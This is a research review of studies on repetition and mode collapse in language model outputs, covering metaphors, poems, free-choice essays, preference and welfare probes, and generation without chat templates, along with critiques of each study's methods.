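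The labelled pairs matter because the clustering is partly circular, using the same embeddings to form the groups and to measure the similarity between them. The usual clustering method also failed on 34 of the 50 requests, and the researchers fell back on one that divided the answers into five groups. Using three or eight groups instead barely changed the median.

The floor also varies between requests, from 0.26 to 0.90 by the clustering method, so a similarity of 0.8 would be strong evidence of repetition for a request at the low end and no evidence for one at the high end. The floor exceeds 0.7 for 30 of the 50 requests with clustering and for 8 of the 15 with labels. It is often this high because two answers to the same request usually share a language, a subject, a rough length and the tone of a chat assistant, even when their ideas differ.

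The similarity scores of individual pairs overlap in the same way. Among pairs labelled as having different ideas, 54% scored above 0.7 and 20% above 0.8. When the clustering method was used instead of the labels, the figures were 61% and 32%. Schaeffer and colleagues also compared pairs that share an idea with pairs that don't, and found that the pair with the shared idea had the higher score 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

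Part of the effect remains above the floor. Jiang and colleagues report that 61.2% of pairs have a similarity above 0.8 under min-p sampling, which is two to three times the floor figures of 20% and 32%. This comparison is rough, because the figures come from different groups of models. Jiang and colleagues also call the 61.2% a share of pairs, while their charts count requests by average similarity. If it is really a share of requests, it is not directly comparable with a share of pairs.

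The evidence for convergence between models weakens more. The lowest average similarities between two models, around 0.71, are about what two different ideas would score. A random draw of 50 answers from the pool would include about 22 of the 25 models, since each model has a 12.5% chance of being left out. The observed figure for the 50 most similar answers is eight models, which is closer to what we would see if each model gave its own distinct answers than if the models' answers were fully mixed, although nobody has worked out what figure 25 independent writers would produce.

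One weakness of the floor is that it comes entirely from model answers. If chat models share habits of phrasing, those habits make different ideas look alike and raise the floor. Schaeffer and colleagues found that style hardly matters when the subjects differ, since one model's answers to unrelated requests were barely more alike (0.111) than those of two different models (0.109). Establishing whether style matters within a subject would require a matched set of human answers. The team tried to collect one for three requests, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

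The October 2026 text of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the comparison with random pairs as only a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. It also calls changes to training one part of a broader solution, whereas the wording Schaeffer and colleagues quote said solutions were needed at the training level.

### What remains when ideas are counted

Because similarity scores are such a poor guide to ideas, Schaeffer and colleagues collected 9,000 new answers to count the ideas instead. Each prompt was "Write a metaphor about" followed by one of twelve topics they had fixed in advance. Fifteen models answered each prompt 50 times at temperature 1: six Claude models up to Opus 4.6, five from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, and four Gemini models up to a preview of 3.1 Pro. Top-p was 0.9 except for the Claude models, for which the researchers set only the temperature. The average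 similarity between a model's own answers was 0.805, so by this measure the newer models were about as repetitive as those in the 2025 study.

Of the 750 answers about time, 604 (80.5%) compared it to a river. The next most common comparisons were to a sculptor (18.4%), a pickpocket (16.4%) and a weaver (13.6%). The shares total more than 100% because 132 answers, nearly all from a few models, listed several metaphors for the user to choose from. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river and no other comparison exceeded 5.2%, so the answers do not form two clusters.

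The results for the 43 older models are similar. The river appears in 90.2% of their answers about time, and weaving in only 3.3%. The flat map in the original paper was misleading partly because it left out most of the variation. A two-dimensional map of the older models' answers captures only about 18% of it. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore refute the description of two clusters, but the pattern they describe instead, one dominant metaphor and a long tail of rare ones, is if anything more concentrated.

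Answers about time also cover an unusually narrow range of ideas. In a separate count, Claude Fable 5 labelled each of 100 answers per topic with a single idea, and the researchers repeated the count with a second sample. The averages are as follows.

| Topic | Modal share | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Change | 71.5% | 1.57 |
| Time | 68.0% | 1.63 |
| The Internet | 62.5% | 2.40 |
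| Travel | 42.0% | 2.95 |
| Love | 41.0% | 3.31 |
| Friendship | 36.0% | 2.84 |
| Ambition | 29.5% | 3.83 |
| Silence | 24.0% | 3.95 |
| Food | 24.0% | 4.33 |
| Hope | 24.0% | 4.42 |
| Beauty | 23.5% | 3.88 |
| Nature | 23.0% | 4.90 |

Replacing "change" with "nature" in the prompt lowers the share of answers that give the most common idea from about 70% to 23%, so no single degree of mode collapse describes these models, even for metaphors. A study that tested only "change" would have found much more mode collapse than one that tested only "nature". Yet fifteen models from three companies still gave the same idea about nature in nearly a quarter of their answers.

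The effective numbers leave out any idea with fewer than ten answers out of 100, so they understate the tail. The labelling also adds noise. For the Internet, the modal share was 73% in one sample and 52% in the other. Sampling alone would not normally produce a gap that large, and the labelling model probably grouped the answers differently the second time. The shares also pool all fifteen models, so a share of 23% could come from models that each vary a lot or from models that each repeat a different idea.

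It is also unclear how much these figures differ from what people would write. The comparison of time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and a thousand people given the same request might well choose it often. If they did, the models would be reproducing a human habit, and the 80.5% figure would not be a sign of collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues think the most useful next experiment would be to collect a matched set of human answers.

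### A million poems

Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, studied repetition in about 1.13 million poems. (Hamilton also ran the story study.) Nineteen models each wrote a prompt for every combination of 15 poetic forms and 248 topics, for a total of 70,680 prompts. Sixteen of these models, all open, then each wrote about one poem per prompt at their default sampling settings.

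The design therefore varies the wording of the request instead of repeating one prompt. For any one form and topic, each model wrote about 19 poems, each from a differently worded request.

Two haiku about incarceration, for example, open almost identically. OLMo 3.1 32B's begins "Cold stone walls confine", and Llama 3.2 3B's begins "Cold steel walls confine". Matthews and Hamilton measured overlap by dividing the number of content words two poems share by the number of different content words in the pair. By a rough count, these two haiku share 3 of 19, or about 0.16, which is also the average for haiku. Couplets had the lowest average, at 0.08. Overlap for every form and every model was higher than between randomly matched poems.

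The same words turned up across all the topics. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the smallest Ministral model did so in 65%. GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66%. Openings also repeated, and 16.8% of the Ministral poems began with "in twilight's hush".

Rhymes were similarly concentrated. Depending on the model, the most common 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of all rhymes counted, and the most common 1% of content words for 46% to 62% of word occurrences. In 1,442 published human poems, the figures were 12% and 25%. Matthews and Hamilton warn that the human collection is far smaller, has a different mix of forms and topics, and represents unusually skilled writers. Its size alone could explain part of the gap, because a larger collection contains more rare words, so its top 1% includes more words and covers more of the text.

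The models also used many rhymes beyond these favourites. If we count only rhymes within two lines of each other, every model rhymed at least 3,794 different words, and OLMo 3.1 32B rhymed 6,929. Each model produced between 9,817 and 20,077 different rhyming pairs. Larger models tended to rhyme more words, with a correlation of about 0.76. Matthews and Hamilton call the models lazy because they can produce thousands of rhymes but mostly reuse a few. The counts include some accidental rhymes and don't measure how good the rarer ones are.

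The favourites also differ by family, so the convergence between models is only partial. Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model exceeded 2%. Gemma was also the only family to open poems with dust motes or to use the words "initially" and "relatively". The Ministral models mixed in French, and the Qwen models wrote "unrelentless" in 20 poems. An average similarity score can hide these differences, because two models that both write about light and silence will score as similar even if each has habits the other lacks.

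### Cause, range and richer requests

A bare request reveals little about what a model does with a more detailed one. Jentzsch and Kersting tried a few more detailed requests by hand. When asked for a joke about cats, ChatGPT kept the question-and-answer form but lost the pun, saying that the cat raised its paw to catch a snowflake. When asked about physics students, it adapted an old joke quite well, and repeated requests about machine learning produced several different jokes. A few chosen examples can't give a rate, but they show that ChatGPT could produce jokes beyond the 25. Schaeffer and colleagues lowered the share of the most common metaphor just by rewording the request.

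The counts don't show the cause either, since training text, post-training or a hidden prompt could each have made the scarecrow joke the most common. Jiang and colleagues list shared training data, alignment, memorisation and contamination with other models' output as possible explanations for similarity between models, but don't determine which is responsible. Telling them apart requires experiments that change one of these factors while keeping the request the same.

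## Asking the model to choose its own subject

When asked for a metaphor about time, a model chooses only the comparison. Some researchers also let it choose the subject, with prompts such as "Write about anything you want", and treat the most frequent subjects as evidence of what the model prefers. Frequency alone is not enough to establish a preference. GPT-4o usually picks 7 when asked for a random digit in a fresh session, but few people would conclude that it likes the number.

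### Four hundred essays

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) sent this invitation 20 times to each of 20 models from ten providers, at temperature 1. A second sentence gave the models complete freedom of topic, format and style. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Llama 3.3 70B, which was also one of the 20 writers, then labelled the theme, tone and form of each piece. It labelled 336 of the 400 pieces (84%) contemplative. The next most common tones were whimsical (19 pieces) and lyrical (17). The main theme was memory in 38 pieces and attention in 28, and others dealt with silence, stillness, imperfection or aimlessness. The models rarely wrote to inform or instruct, although that is most of what they do for users. They differed in their mix of essays, stories, poems and hybrids but chose much the same subjects.

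Wang and colleagues call the convergence on topics remarkable, but their figures are stronger evidence of convergence in tone. Memory accounts for 9.5% of the pieces, whereas in the metaphor counts by Schaeffer and colleagues, the most common metaphor had a 23% share even for nature, the most varied topic. However, a writer with complete freedom has far more subjects to choose from than there are common metaphors for nature, so 9.5% is still a large share.

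The theme counts also depend on the annotator. Llama described each theme in its own words, sorted the descriptions into categories, and merged similar categories until the list stopped changing or shrank to 25. With 25 categories, an even spread would put 16 essays in each, and fewer categories would raise the counts even if the essays were the same. "Contemplative" is also a broad label that might fit most personal essays by human writers. The paper does not report comparing these labels with human readers' judgments or collecting human essays written to the same invitation.

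### Free time with a computer

Wang and colleagues also gave each model 20 sessions of at most ten turns in an empty Linux environment, where it could run commands, search the web, open pages or end the session. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly drew mathematical pictures, such as the Mandelbrot set and Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Weaker models, including Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3, often got confused by the tools and quit early.

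The researchers conclude that models converge when they write and diverge when they have tools, but the tools were not the only thing that changed. The paper describes the two prompts as the same, yet its appendix shows that the agents' prompt opens with "You have some free time", which the essay prompt doesn't mention. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled the sessions and sorted them by type of task rather than by theme. Part of the divergence also reflects skill, since a model that can't operate the tools won't draw a Mandelbrot set even if it would prefer to.

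Even so, the agents could have written an essay about memory and saved it to a file. If the essays came from a general tendency toward contemplation, these sessions should probably have contained more of it.

An agent's behaviour also depends on the tools it has. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six models a memory store and a way to message a human operator, but they could not access the web or run code. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. GPT-5 and o3 set themselves projects in every run, including an algorithm based on ant colonies. Claude Opus 4.1 spent all three runs on its own nature, and the other models varied between runs. An agent with only its memory and an operator has little to investigate besides itself. Szeider's system prompt also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", and he ran the models at temperatures of 0.2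 or below, which makes similar runs more likely. He attributes the patterns to training data and architecture rather than self-awareness.

*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) instead gave ten models, many of them small, plenty of realistic public-service records, such as a city's budget proposals, with instructions like "Do what you want." In 80% of these runs, the agent wrote no file and was still going when it reached the turn or time limit, usually after reading the same records repeatedly. The share of runs that produced a file or a self-chosen task ranged from 0% for Gemma 3 12B to 90% for Apertus 8B.

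Kozachek and Srivastava then reworded the instructions for two of the models. Llama 3.1 8B still wrote empty or generic files and Qwen2.5 7B still wrote little or nothing, but the rates changed. Llama's share of productive runs ranged from 30% to 100%, depending on the wording and the set of records. In the education records, Qwen wrote that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original wording, none under one paraphrase and all under another. Kozachek and Srivastava make no claim about preferences.

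### What three Claude models say they would like to discuss

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, looked for ways to measure the welfare of language models, on the assumption that a model might have any. They used three differently worded prompts to identify each model's favourite topics before testing whether it acted on them. They sent each prompt 100 times, in separate calls at temperature 1, to each of Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. One prompt read "Please feel free to talk about anything you want, any topic you like." The others asked what the model would "most like to talk about or work on", either "if you could select anything" or "if given complete freedom".

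Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, extracted five keywords from every answer, and the researchers ranked them by frequency. The two most common keywords for each prompt were as follows.

| Model | "Feel free to talk about anything" | "If you could select anything" | "If given complete freedom" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | liminal (31), spaces (29) | consciousness (74), understanding (66) | understanding (84), consciousness (49) |
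| Sonnet 4 | communication (53), AI (29) | consciousness (80), experience (55) | consciousness (79), understanding (63) |
| Sonnet 3.7 | evolution (55), communication (44) | AI (78), creativity (49) | creativity (44), language (40) |

The two "most like" prompts gave similar results for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, but the open invitation to talk did not. When the researchers asked Opus 4 what it would most like to discuss, consciousness had 74 mentions. With the open invitation, it had at most 10, because it was not among the ten most common keywords and the tenth had 10 mentions. Asking a model what it would like probably leads it to describe itself, and an AI describing its own interests has an obvious reason to bring up consciousness. When invited to talk, Opus 4 wrote about empty in-between places, tidal pools and glowing sea creatures.

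Tagliabue and Dung think that these answers touched on the same themes indirectly, and that classifying them by meaning would have worked better than using keywords. That may be right, but whether the theme recurs would then depend largely on how the annotator reads a paragraph about tidal pools. Keywords, on the other hand, split one topic into several, as with "liminal" and "spaces", which often came from the same phrase.

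Their second experiment shows how far an irrelevant instruction can shift a model's description of itself. The models rated 42 statements about well-being, each in a fresh session. Opus 4's total averaged 178 on a scale from 42 to 294, and rose to 204 when the prompt also told it to put its answer in a code block. Repeated runs under the same instructions typically differed by only about five points. The researchers conclude that the questionnaire does not track one stable state.

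### From a frequent topic to a preference

Wang and colleagues define preferences as "stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks". On this definition, a model can have preferences without having feelings, but a preference still involves a comparison. A model prefers consciousness to cooking only if it chooses consciousness when offered both, including in situations unlike the original prompt. Counting the essays on each topic measures only how likely the model is to choose that topic in response to one prompt.

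The request itself may influence which subject a model chooses, as it does with people. Someone who has to say a few words at a wedding will talk about love, whatever they talk about at home. "Write about anything", with freedom of format and style, reads like a writing-class exercise, and a reflective essay is a conventional response to it. A theme that recurs across wordings is some evidence against this explanation, but only if the wordings suggest different kinds of writing, which "If you could select anything" and "if given complete freedom" hardly do.

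Training may also directly teach a model which subject to choose. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes a method for giving an assistant a chosen personality. The final stage trains the model on 12,000 transcripts, some in which it reflects on its own character and others in which it converses with itself, usually with little or no guidance about the topic. A model trained this way has practised on something very close to a free-choice prompt. It is mostly unknown whether the companies behind the 20 models in the essay study use such data. Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives do not easily explain many of the preferences they found, but they acknowledge that they had no base models for comparison.

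In Tagliabue and Dung's pilot tests, training led most commercial models to refuse to answer questions about themselves up to 80–100% of the time. They point out that a model's denials are not evidence about whether it has feelings if developers rewarded it for making them, and that the same applies to a model trained to claim that it suffers.

A trained habit could still be a preference, since people also acquire their tastes. It matters whether the habit also appears with other kinds of prompt than the one that produced it. Both papers tested this by offering the models alternatives.

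### Four rooms and a supply of coins

Tagliabue and Dung built a text environment with four rooms off a hallway, each containing 20 letters. One room held letters about the topics the model had favoured in the baseline. The others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. The researchers shuffled the rooms between sessions and began each session with a tour showing the first 25 words of every letter. The model could then move between rooms, read letters and reply to them, or wait.

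Each model had ten sessions of free exploration, ten in which rooms charged coins for entry, and ten in which rooms paid coins. The favourite-topic room had the worst terms in both coin conditions. It cost 20 coins when the criticism room cost 2, and it paid 2 when the criticism room paid 20. The table gives the average share of letters that the models read from the favourite-topic room. An even split would be 25%.

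| Model | Free exploration | Entry costs coins | Entry earns coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

The experiment's design gives only weak support to Tagliabue and Dung's argument that even a 25% share indicates a strong preference when the terms are ten times worse. The coins took effect after the fourth letter, but the shares cover whole sessions. In the sessions with rewards, Sonnet 4 never read more than four letters from the favourite-topic room, so it could have read all of them before the rewards began. Models paid to enter a room but not to read, and the coins had no other use. In the eight priced sessions for which the paper gives Opus 4's final balance, it spent at most 72 of its 200 coins, enough for three visits to its favourite room. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that nobody knows what the coins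 meant to the models.

The choice of the first room is a cleaner test. By the paper's description, the three conditions did not differ at that point, so all 30 sessions per model can be pooled. Opus 4 went to the favourite-topic room first in 23 sessions, Sonnet 4 in 26 and Sonnet 3.7 in 16, while random choice would give seven or eight. The baseline answers therefore predicted the two Claude 4 models' choices in a different setting. They predicted Sonnet 3.7's less well, even though it had mentioned AI in one baseline prompt about as often as Sonnet 4 had mentioned consciousness. In four of its ten free sessions, Sonnet 3.7 read exactly two letters from every room, as if working through a checklist.

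None of this shows that the models cared about the particular topics in their baseline answers. The alternatives were coding, chores and insults, so a room of letters about medieval history might have attracted them just as much. Researchers could easily check this by swapping the letters between models. If Opus 4 were equally drawn to Sonnet 3.7's topics, its own baseline would be little evidence of what it preferred.

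### Choosing which question to answer

Wang and colleagues offered more varied alternatives. For each free-form piece by the models, they had Llama 3.3 70B write a question that somebody on the website Quora might ask to get such an answer. They combined 20 of these "leisure" questions with 180 real Quora questions in nine categories, such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. Each model chose between two questions 900 times and had to answer the one it picked.

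The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The gap between two ratings gives the probability that a model picks the higher-rated option:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

Leisure questions ranked first for nearly every model, often by hundreds of points. Product recommendations and ethical judgements ranked far down for all 20 models. The typical gap between a model's highest and lowest category was over 600 points, which corresponds to a 97% chance of choosing the higher one. The ratings account for the order of the options, which strongly affected some models' choices. Llama 3.3 70B would have picked the first of two equally attractive questions about 94% of the time.

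This is much better evidence of preference than the essays alone, because the models repeatedly turned down real alternatives. It is less clear what they preferred. Only the leisure questions were written by a model, Llama, so their wording may have helped them, although Llama was told to imitate the messy style of real users. The questions also came from the pooled writing of many models, so they can't show that a model favours its own subjects. One of them, which asks what is so special about fungi, could easily count as a request to explain a concept, the next most popular category. The models may just have liked general questions with safe, interesting answers. That would fit a separate analysis, which found that they strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

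The only consequence for a model of choosing a question was having to answer it. Another experiment in the paper varied the amount of work by offering a shorter and a longer version of the same task. At similar output lengths, most models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models. The choices therefore depended on the kind of work, which the essay counts could not have shown.

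### Beyond the choice itself

The evidence is mixed on whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a single ranking to each model's choices. The rankings predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. But according to Wang and colleagues' summary, Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable effect when they tried to use these preferences to improve the models' performance on tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that preferences estimated from simple one-off decisions did not carry over directly to strategic games. In contrast, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task that earned a donation depended on who would receive the money.

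Even consistent choices may belong to the character the model is playing. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, used the internal activations of two models to predict which of two tasks each would choose. In one model, Gemma-3-27B, they could change the choices by shifting the activations along the direction that predicted them. When a prompt gave the model an evil persona, its preferences tended to be the opposite of the usual assistant's, yet a predictor trained on the assistant still predicted them. An essay written in response to a bare invitation comes from the default assistant character, and a different system prompt could lead the same model to choose quite different subjects.

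## Near-empty prompts without the chat format

In free-choice experiments like these, researchers normally put the prompt inside a chat template, so the model writes as an assistant replying to a user. With an open model, they can leave the template out. The model then continues the text much as a base model would, though post-training can still affect what it writes. Kwon and Zou did this with sixteen chat models to see what they write about when the prompt names no subject.

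### Thirty-six ways to begin

The experiment used 36 openings, six in each of six styles: conversational fillers ("Actually,"), phrases that often precede reasoning ("Let's think step by step."), statements ("I want to talk about something."), questions ("Shall we explore something?"), beginnings of academic prose ("This article presents") and bare punctuation.

For each text, the researchers picked an opening at random and let the model continue until it ended the text itself or reached 4,096 tokens, with a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. Each of the 16 models wrote 16,000 texts, or about 444 per opening, for a total of 256,000. Two of the models belong to OpenAI's gpt-oss family, two to DeepSeek, five to Meta's Llama and seven to Alibaba's Qwen. All are post-trained, and they range from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. When a model got stuck repeating a phrase, the researchers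 cut the text where the repetition began. The model gpt-oss-120b then labelled the subject of the remaining text.

With so many texts, sampling error hardly matters. A 27% share of gpt-oss's 32,000 texts has a margin of error of about half a percentage point. The labels are a bigger source of error. On a subset of 32,768 texts, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same category as gpt-oss-120b for 75% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 72%. Many disagreements were between neighbouring fields, such as medicine and biology. The researchers checked about 200 labels and found them reasonable, but did not measure accuracy against human labels.

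### Code, scripture and exam questions

The gpt-oss models wrote about programming in 27.1% of their texts and mathematics in 24.6%, and the combined share was above half according to all three labelling models. Together, the two subjects made up 22.7% of Qwen's texts and 19.9% of DeepSeek's. Llama wrote the least technical material. Its most common subject was literature, at 9.1%, with psychology at 7.6% and philosophy at 6.7%.

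Some of these habits are much stronger than others. Llama's most common kind of text, literary writing, made up fewer than one in ten of its texts, about a third of the share for gpt-oss's most common kind. DeepSeek wrote religious texts more often than the other models, but they were only 4.6% of its output, compared with 2.6% for Qwen, 1.9% for Llama and less than 0.05% for gpt-oss. Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions.

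Every family also covered a wide range of other subjects, and 98.6% of the collection fell into 123 categories with at least 50 texts each. Mathematics and programming were among the top five subjects for every family. This mix is very different from the mostly contemplative essays that Wang and colleagues collected.

The model families also wrote about different topics within the same subject. In programming, gpt-oss mostly wrote about designing algorithms, Llama and Qwen about Python, and DeepSeek about Fortran, an old language for scientific computing. In mathematics, gpt-oss tended to write about number theory and the others about algebra, often just basic arithmetic or simple polynomials.

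Claude Opus 4.5 also graded the difficulty of 31,732 mathematics and programming texts. It rated 68.2% of gpt-oss's programming texts advanced or expert, compared with 56.4% for DeepSeek, 35.7% for Qwen and 27.6% for Llama. (Kwon and Zou's summary page gives the 68.2% for mathematics and programming together, but in the paper it covers programming only.) The grading instructions put competition and job-interview problems in the expert category, which favours gpt-oss because it often writes in that format. When Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated the grading, gpt-oss still ranked highest, but by a smaller margin.

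Except for the two DeepSeek models, models in the same family generated text on very similar subjects. Kwon and Zou measured this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. It was 0.06 between the two gpt-oss models, although one is six times the size of the other, and 0.07 between two versions of a large Qwen model, one of which generates reasoning before its answer. They also split the openings into two halves with the same mix of styles. For the gpt-oss family, the average divergence between the halves was 0.075, slightly more than between its two models.

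The style of the opening mattered more. Mathematics and programming were among the most common subjects after fillers, reasoning phrases and punctuation, while academic openings led more often to medicine and biology. An opening that names no subject can still suggest a kind of document. "The findings demonstrate" could come from the abstract of a medical paper, and "Let's think step by step." could introduce the solution to a maths problem. The published percentages weight the six styles equally, so a different mix would change them.

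### Texts that get stuck

Researchers call text degenerate when it gets stuck repeating the same phrase. Kwon and Zou counted a text as degenerate if it repeated a phrase of at least ten characters at least five times in a row and the repetition made up at least 5% of the text. By this rule, 6.8% of all texts were degenerate, with rates ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. More than 96% of the loops continued until the text reached its length limit, which fits the feedback loop that Holtzman and colleagues described. The rates are not adjusted for length, so a model that tends to finish early has less chance to get stuck.

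The repeated phrases averaged 250 characters for Qwen and only 42 for gpt-oss, which mostly repeated formatting such as empty code blocks. Some loops consisted of polite phrases such as "feel free to" and "let me know", which appeared in 27.8% of Qwen's degenerate texts and 26.9% of gpt-oss's, but in only 0.6% of DeepSeek's. Two-thirds of the Qwen examples also contained emojis, while none of the gpt-oss examples did. Models can apparently keep their assistant habits without the chat template, although some of this language may come from chat transcripts in the original training text.

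Other loops contained links to social media accounts. Most were invented, but one Llama text included Facebook and Instagram links that worked when the researchers tried them in January 2026. Discarding the repeated text, as studies often do, would have hidden this privacy problem.

### From subjects to training data

Kwon and Zou suggest that Qwen writes exam questions because its training included many of them, and that mathematics and programming are common in every model's output because developers value them and benchmarks test them. Both ideas are plausible, but the researchers measured only the output and did not compare it with any training data. The subjects may therefore not show what each model learned from.

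One DeepSeek text shows how hard that step is. It repeats a data record in which a speaker labelled "human" asks a maths question and one labelled "gpt" answers it, a format that people use to share ChatGPT conversations. The text alone doesn't show whether DeepSeek memorised a training example or made up a record in a familiar format.

The best evidence that unprompted text reflects training data comes from base models. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, gave base models only the marker that begins a text and sampled 5,000 to 10,000 continuations from each. A classifier sorted these into web text, code, books, reference works and academic writing. Among models with documented training data, the share of web text in a model's output correlated at 0.916 with the share in its training data. Stylistic features, such as sentence length, correlated less strongly. Models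 trained on more web text therefore tended to write more of it, but the two shares need not be equal.

The models in the sixteen-model study had also gone through post-training, which may have changed what they wrote about. For example, one gpt-oss text begins with "In fact," and weighs possible solutions to a programming contest problem, using "maybe" and "Alternatively". It reads like the notes a reasoning model writes before its answer, so it may come from practice on such problems rather than from web documents. But training a model to reason doesn't always change its subjects, since the two large Qwen models wrote about nearly the same ones.

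The subjects of these texts are also a poor guide to a model's ability. Kwon and Zou point out that law made up less than 0.2% of gpt-oss's texts, the lowest share of any family, yet gpt-oss is not necessarily worse on legal benchmarks. Their evidence is thin, because they cite a benchmark paper from 2023, before gpt-oss existed, and give no scores. Their reasoning still makes sense. A legal question supplies the subject, so it hardly matters how rarely the model raises it unprompted. However, Liu and colleagues found that features of a base model's unprompted text, including how much of it resembled web text, helped to predict its benchmark scores.

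### What the template does to variety

When the chat template is restored, the same openings often produce a short question. For example, if a user's message is "Let's think step by step.", the model may ask what the user would like to think through. Kwon and Zou attribute this to post-training that teaches models to work out what the user wants. They don't report how often it happens, but a user who typed one of these openings into a chat app would probably be asked to clarify.

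The chat template also affects answers to prompts that ask for something. When the researchers asked for metaphors about time without the template, the answers also included comparisons to mirrors, architects, currency and shadows. However, they judged how varied the answers were from a two-dimensional map. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that such maps can mislead.

Yun, An and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *The Price of Format*. They gave five small chat models nine kinds of task, including answering questions, finishing stories and suggesting books, either inside the full template or as a bare instruction. The bare instruction gave more varied results in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. When Llama 3 8B completed short stories, for example, the average embedding distance between two answers rose from 0.19 with the template to 0.38 with the bare instruction.

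For news, travel and book suggestions, the researchers measured variety by entropy instead. Their definition limits this score to a maximum of 1, but many of the values they report are higher, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size. In 1,024 responses to a request for "a random news", the stories were overwhelmingly about science with the template, but also covered sports, health and politics with the bare instruction.

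To find out which part of the template was responsible, Yun and colleagues removed it in steps. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones in the same layout increased variety only a little. Plain "user" and "assistant" labels still limited variety, and only the bare instruction produced the full increase. The narrowing therefore seems to come more from the appearance of a conversation than from particular markers. The format requested for the answer may have a similar effect, since *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that merely asking for structured output narrows the choice of answers.

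The model's next-token probabilities were also more concentrated with the template, particularly early in the answer. This may explain why raising the temperature increased variety less with the template than without it, because temperature has little effect when one token already has nearly all the probability. Asking for creativity within the template also increased variety less than removing the template did. On the short stories, asking for creativity raised a small Llama model's score from 0.20 to 0.23, while removing the template raised it to 0.38.

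Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, attribute the loss of variety in a model's answers to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They made reasoning versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, answer without reasoning first. Accuracy fell on hard tasks, but on almost every task the answers were no more varied. The researchers conclude that changes made when running a model can't by themselves undo the loss.

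They did not vary the chat template, though, so their result is compatible with the other study. Post-training may teach the model to answer narrowly in conversations, and the model may use the template to recognise a conversation. The narrowing would then be in the weights, but leaving out the template would still partly avoid it.

### Letting the model write the user's message

If the template signals a conversation, the part that introduces the user should be enough to produce a user's message. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used this to generate requests from two Llama 3 chat models. The models received only the markers that open a user's turn, and they wrote a request because one normally follows those markers in a transcript. The researchers then put each request into a complete template, and the model answered it.

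In this way they collected about four million requests with answers. A Llama model labelled more than half of the requests in the larger model's set as seeking information. Creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics were the next most common categories. A few formatting tokens can change the kind of text a model produces. Without any markers, Llama models mostly continue documents. With the user's markers they write requests, and with an opening phrase inside the full template they often ask what the user means.

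The requests were good enough to use as training data. Xu and colleagues trained the Llama 3 8B base model on 300,000 filtered conversations and compared it with the chat version, which Meta had trained on more than ten million examples. Their model did slightly better on AlpacaEval 2, a test of following instructions, with an adjusted win rate of 25.1% against 22.9%. It did much worse on school maths problems, solving 48% against 72% for Meta's version.

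It was less clear why a model could write user requests at all, because developers often train it to predict only the assistant's words. Xu and colleagues guessed that models still memorise what requests tend to look like, but did not test this.

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared texts generated by OLMo 2 13B with the model's post-training examples, which are public. They prompted the model with the markers that open a user's turn and searched 939,000 training examples for the closest match to each output. The average embedding similarity to the closest match was 0.892, compared with 0.857 when they gave the model only the marker that begins a text. The gap between the two averages is more informative than either figure alone, because almost any text on a common subject will have a fairly close match among 939,000 examples.

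Some outputs closely match individual training problems. One generated arithmetic problem had the same question and correct answer as a training problem and differed mainly in its wrong answer options. Another model reproduced a question from its reinforcement learning word for word, although that kind of training rewards good answers and does not directly teach a model to repeat the questions.

The requests that a chat model writes therefore partly reproduce its training examples and aren't a sample of what people ask. They don't reflect the proportions of those examples either. Barbero and colleagues found that models reproduced some examples much more readily than others, especially, it seemed, those that resembled earlier training data or existed in many versions.

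### Is this still the assistant?

Post-training teaches a chat model to respond inside a template. Removing the template puts the model in conditions it was not trained for, so researchers who do this may be studying a malfunction. Yun and colleagues found considerable support for this objection when they trained a Llama 3.2 3B base model on conversations in the usual format and tested it with and without the template.

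| Test | Base model | Chat-trained, with template | Chat-trained, without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 26% | 39% | 24% |
| Following exact instructions | 18% | 31% | 16% |
| Writing code | 26% | 16% | 30% |
| Factual questions | 9% | 3% | 9% |

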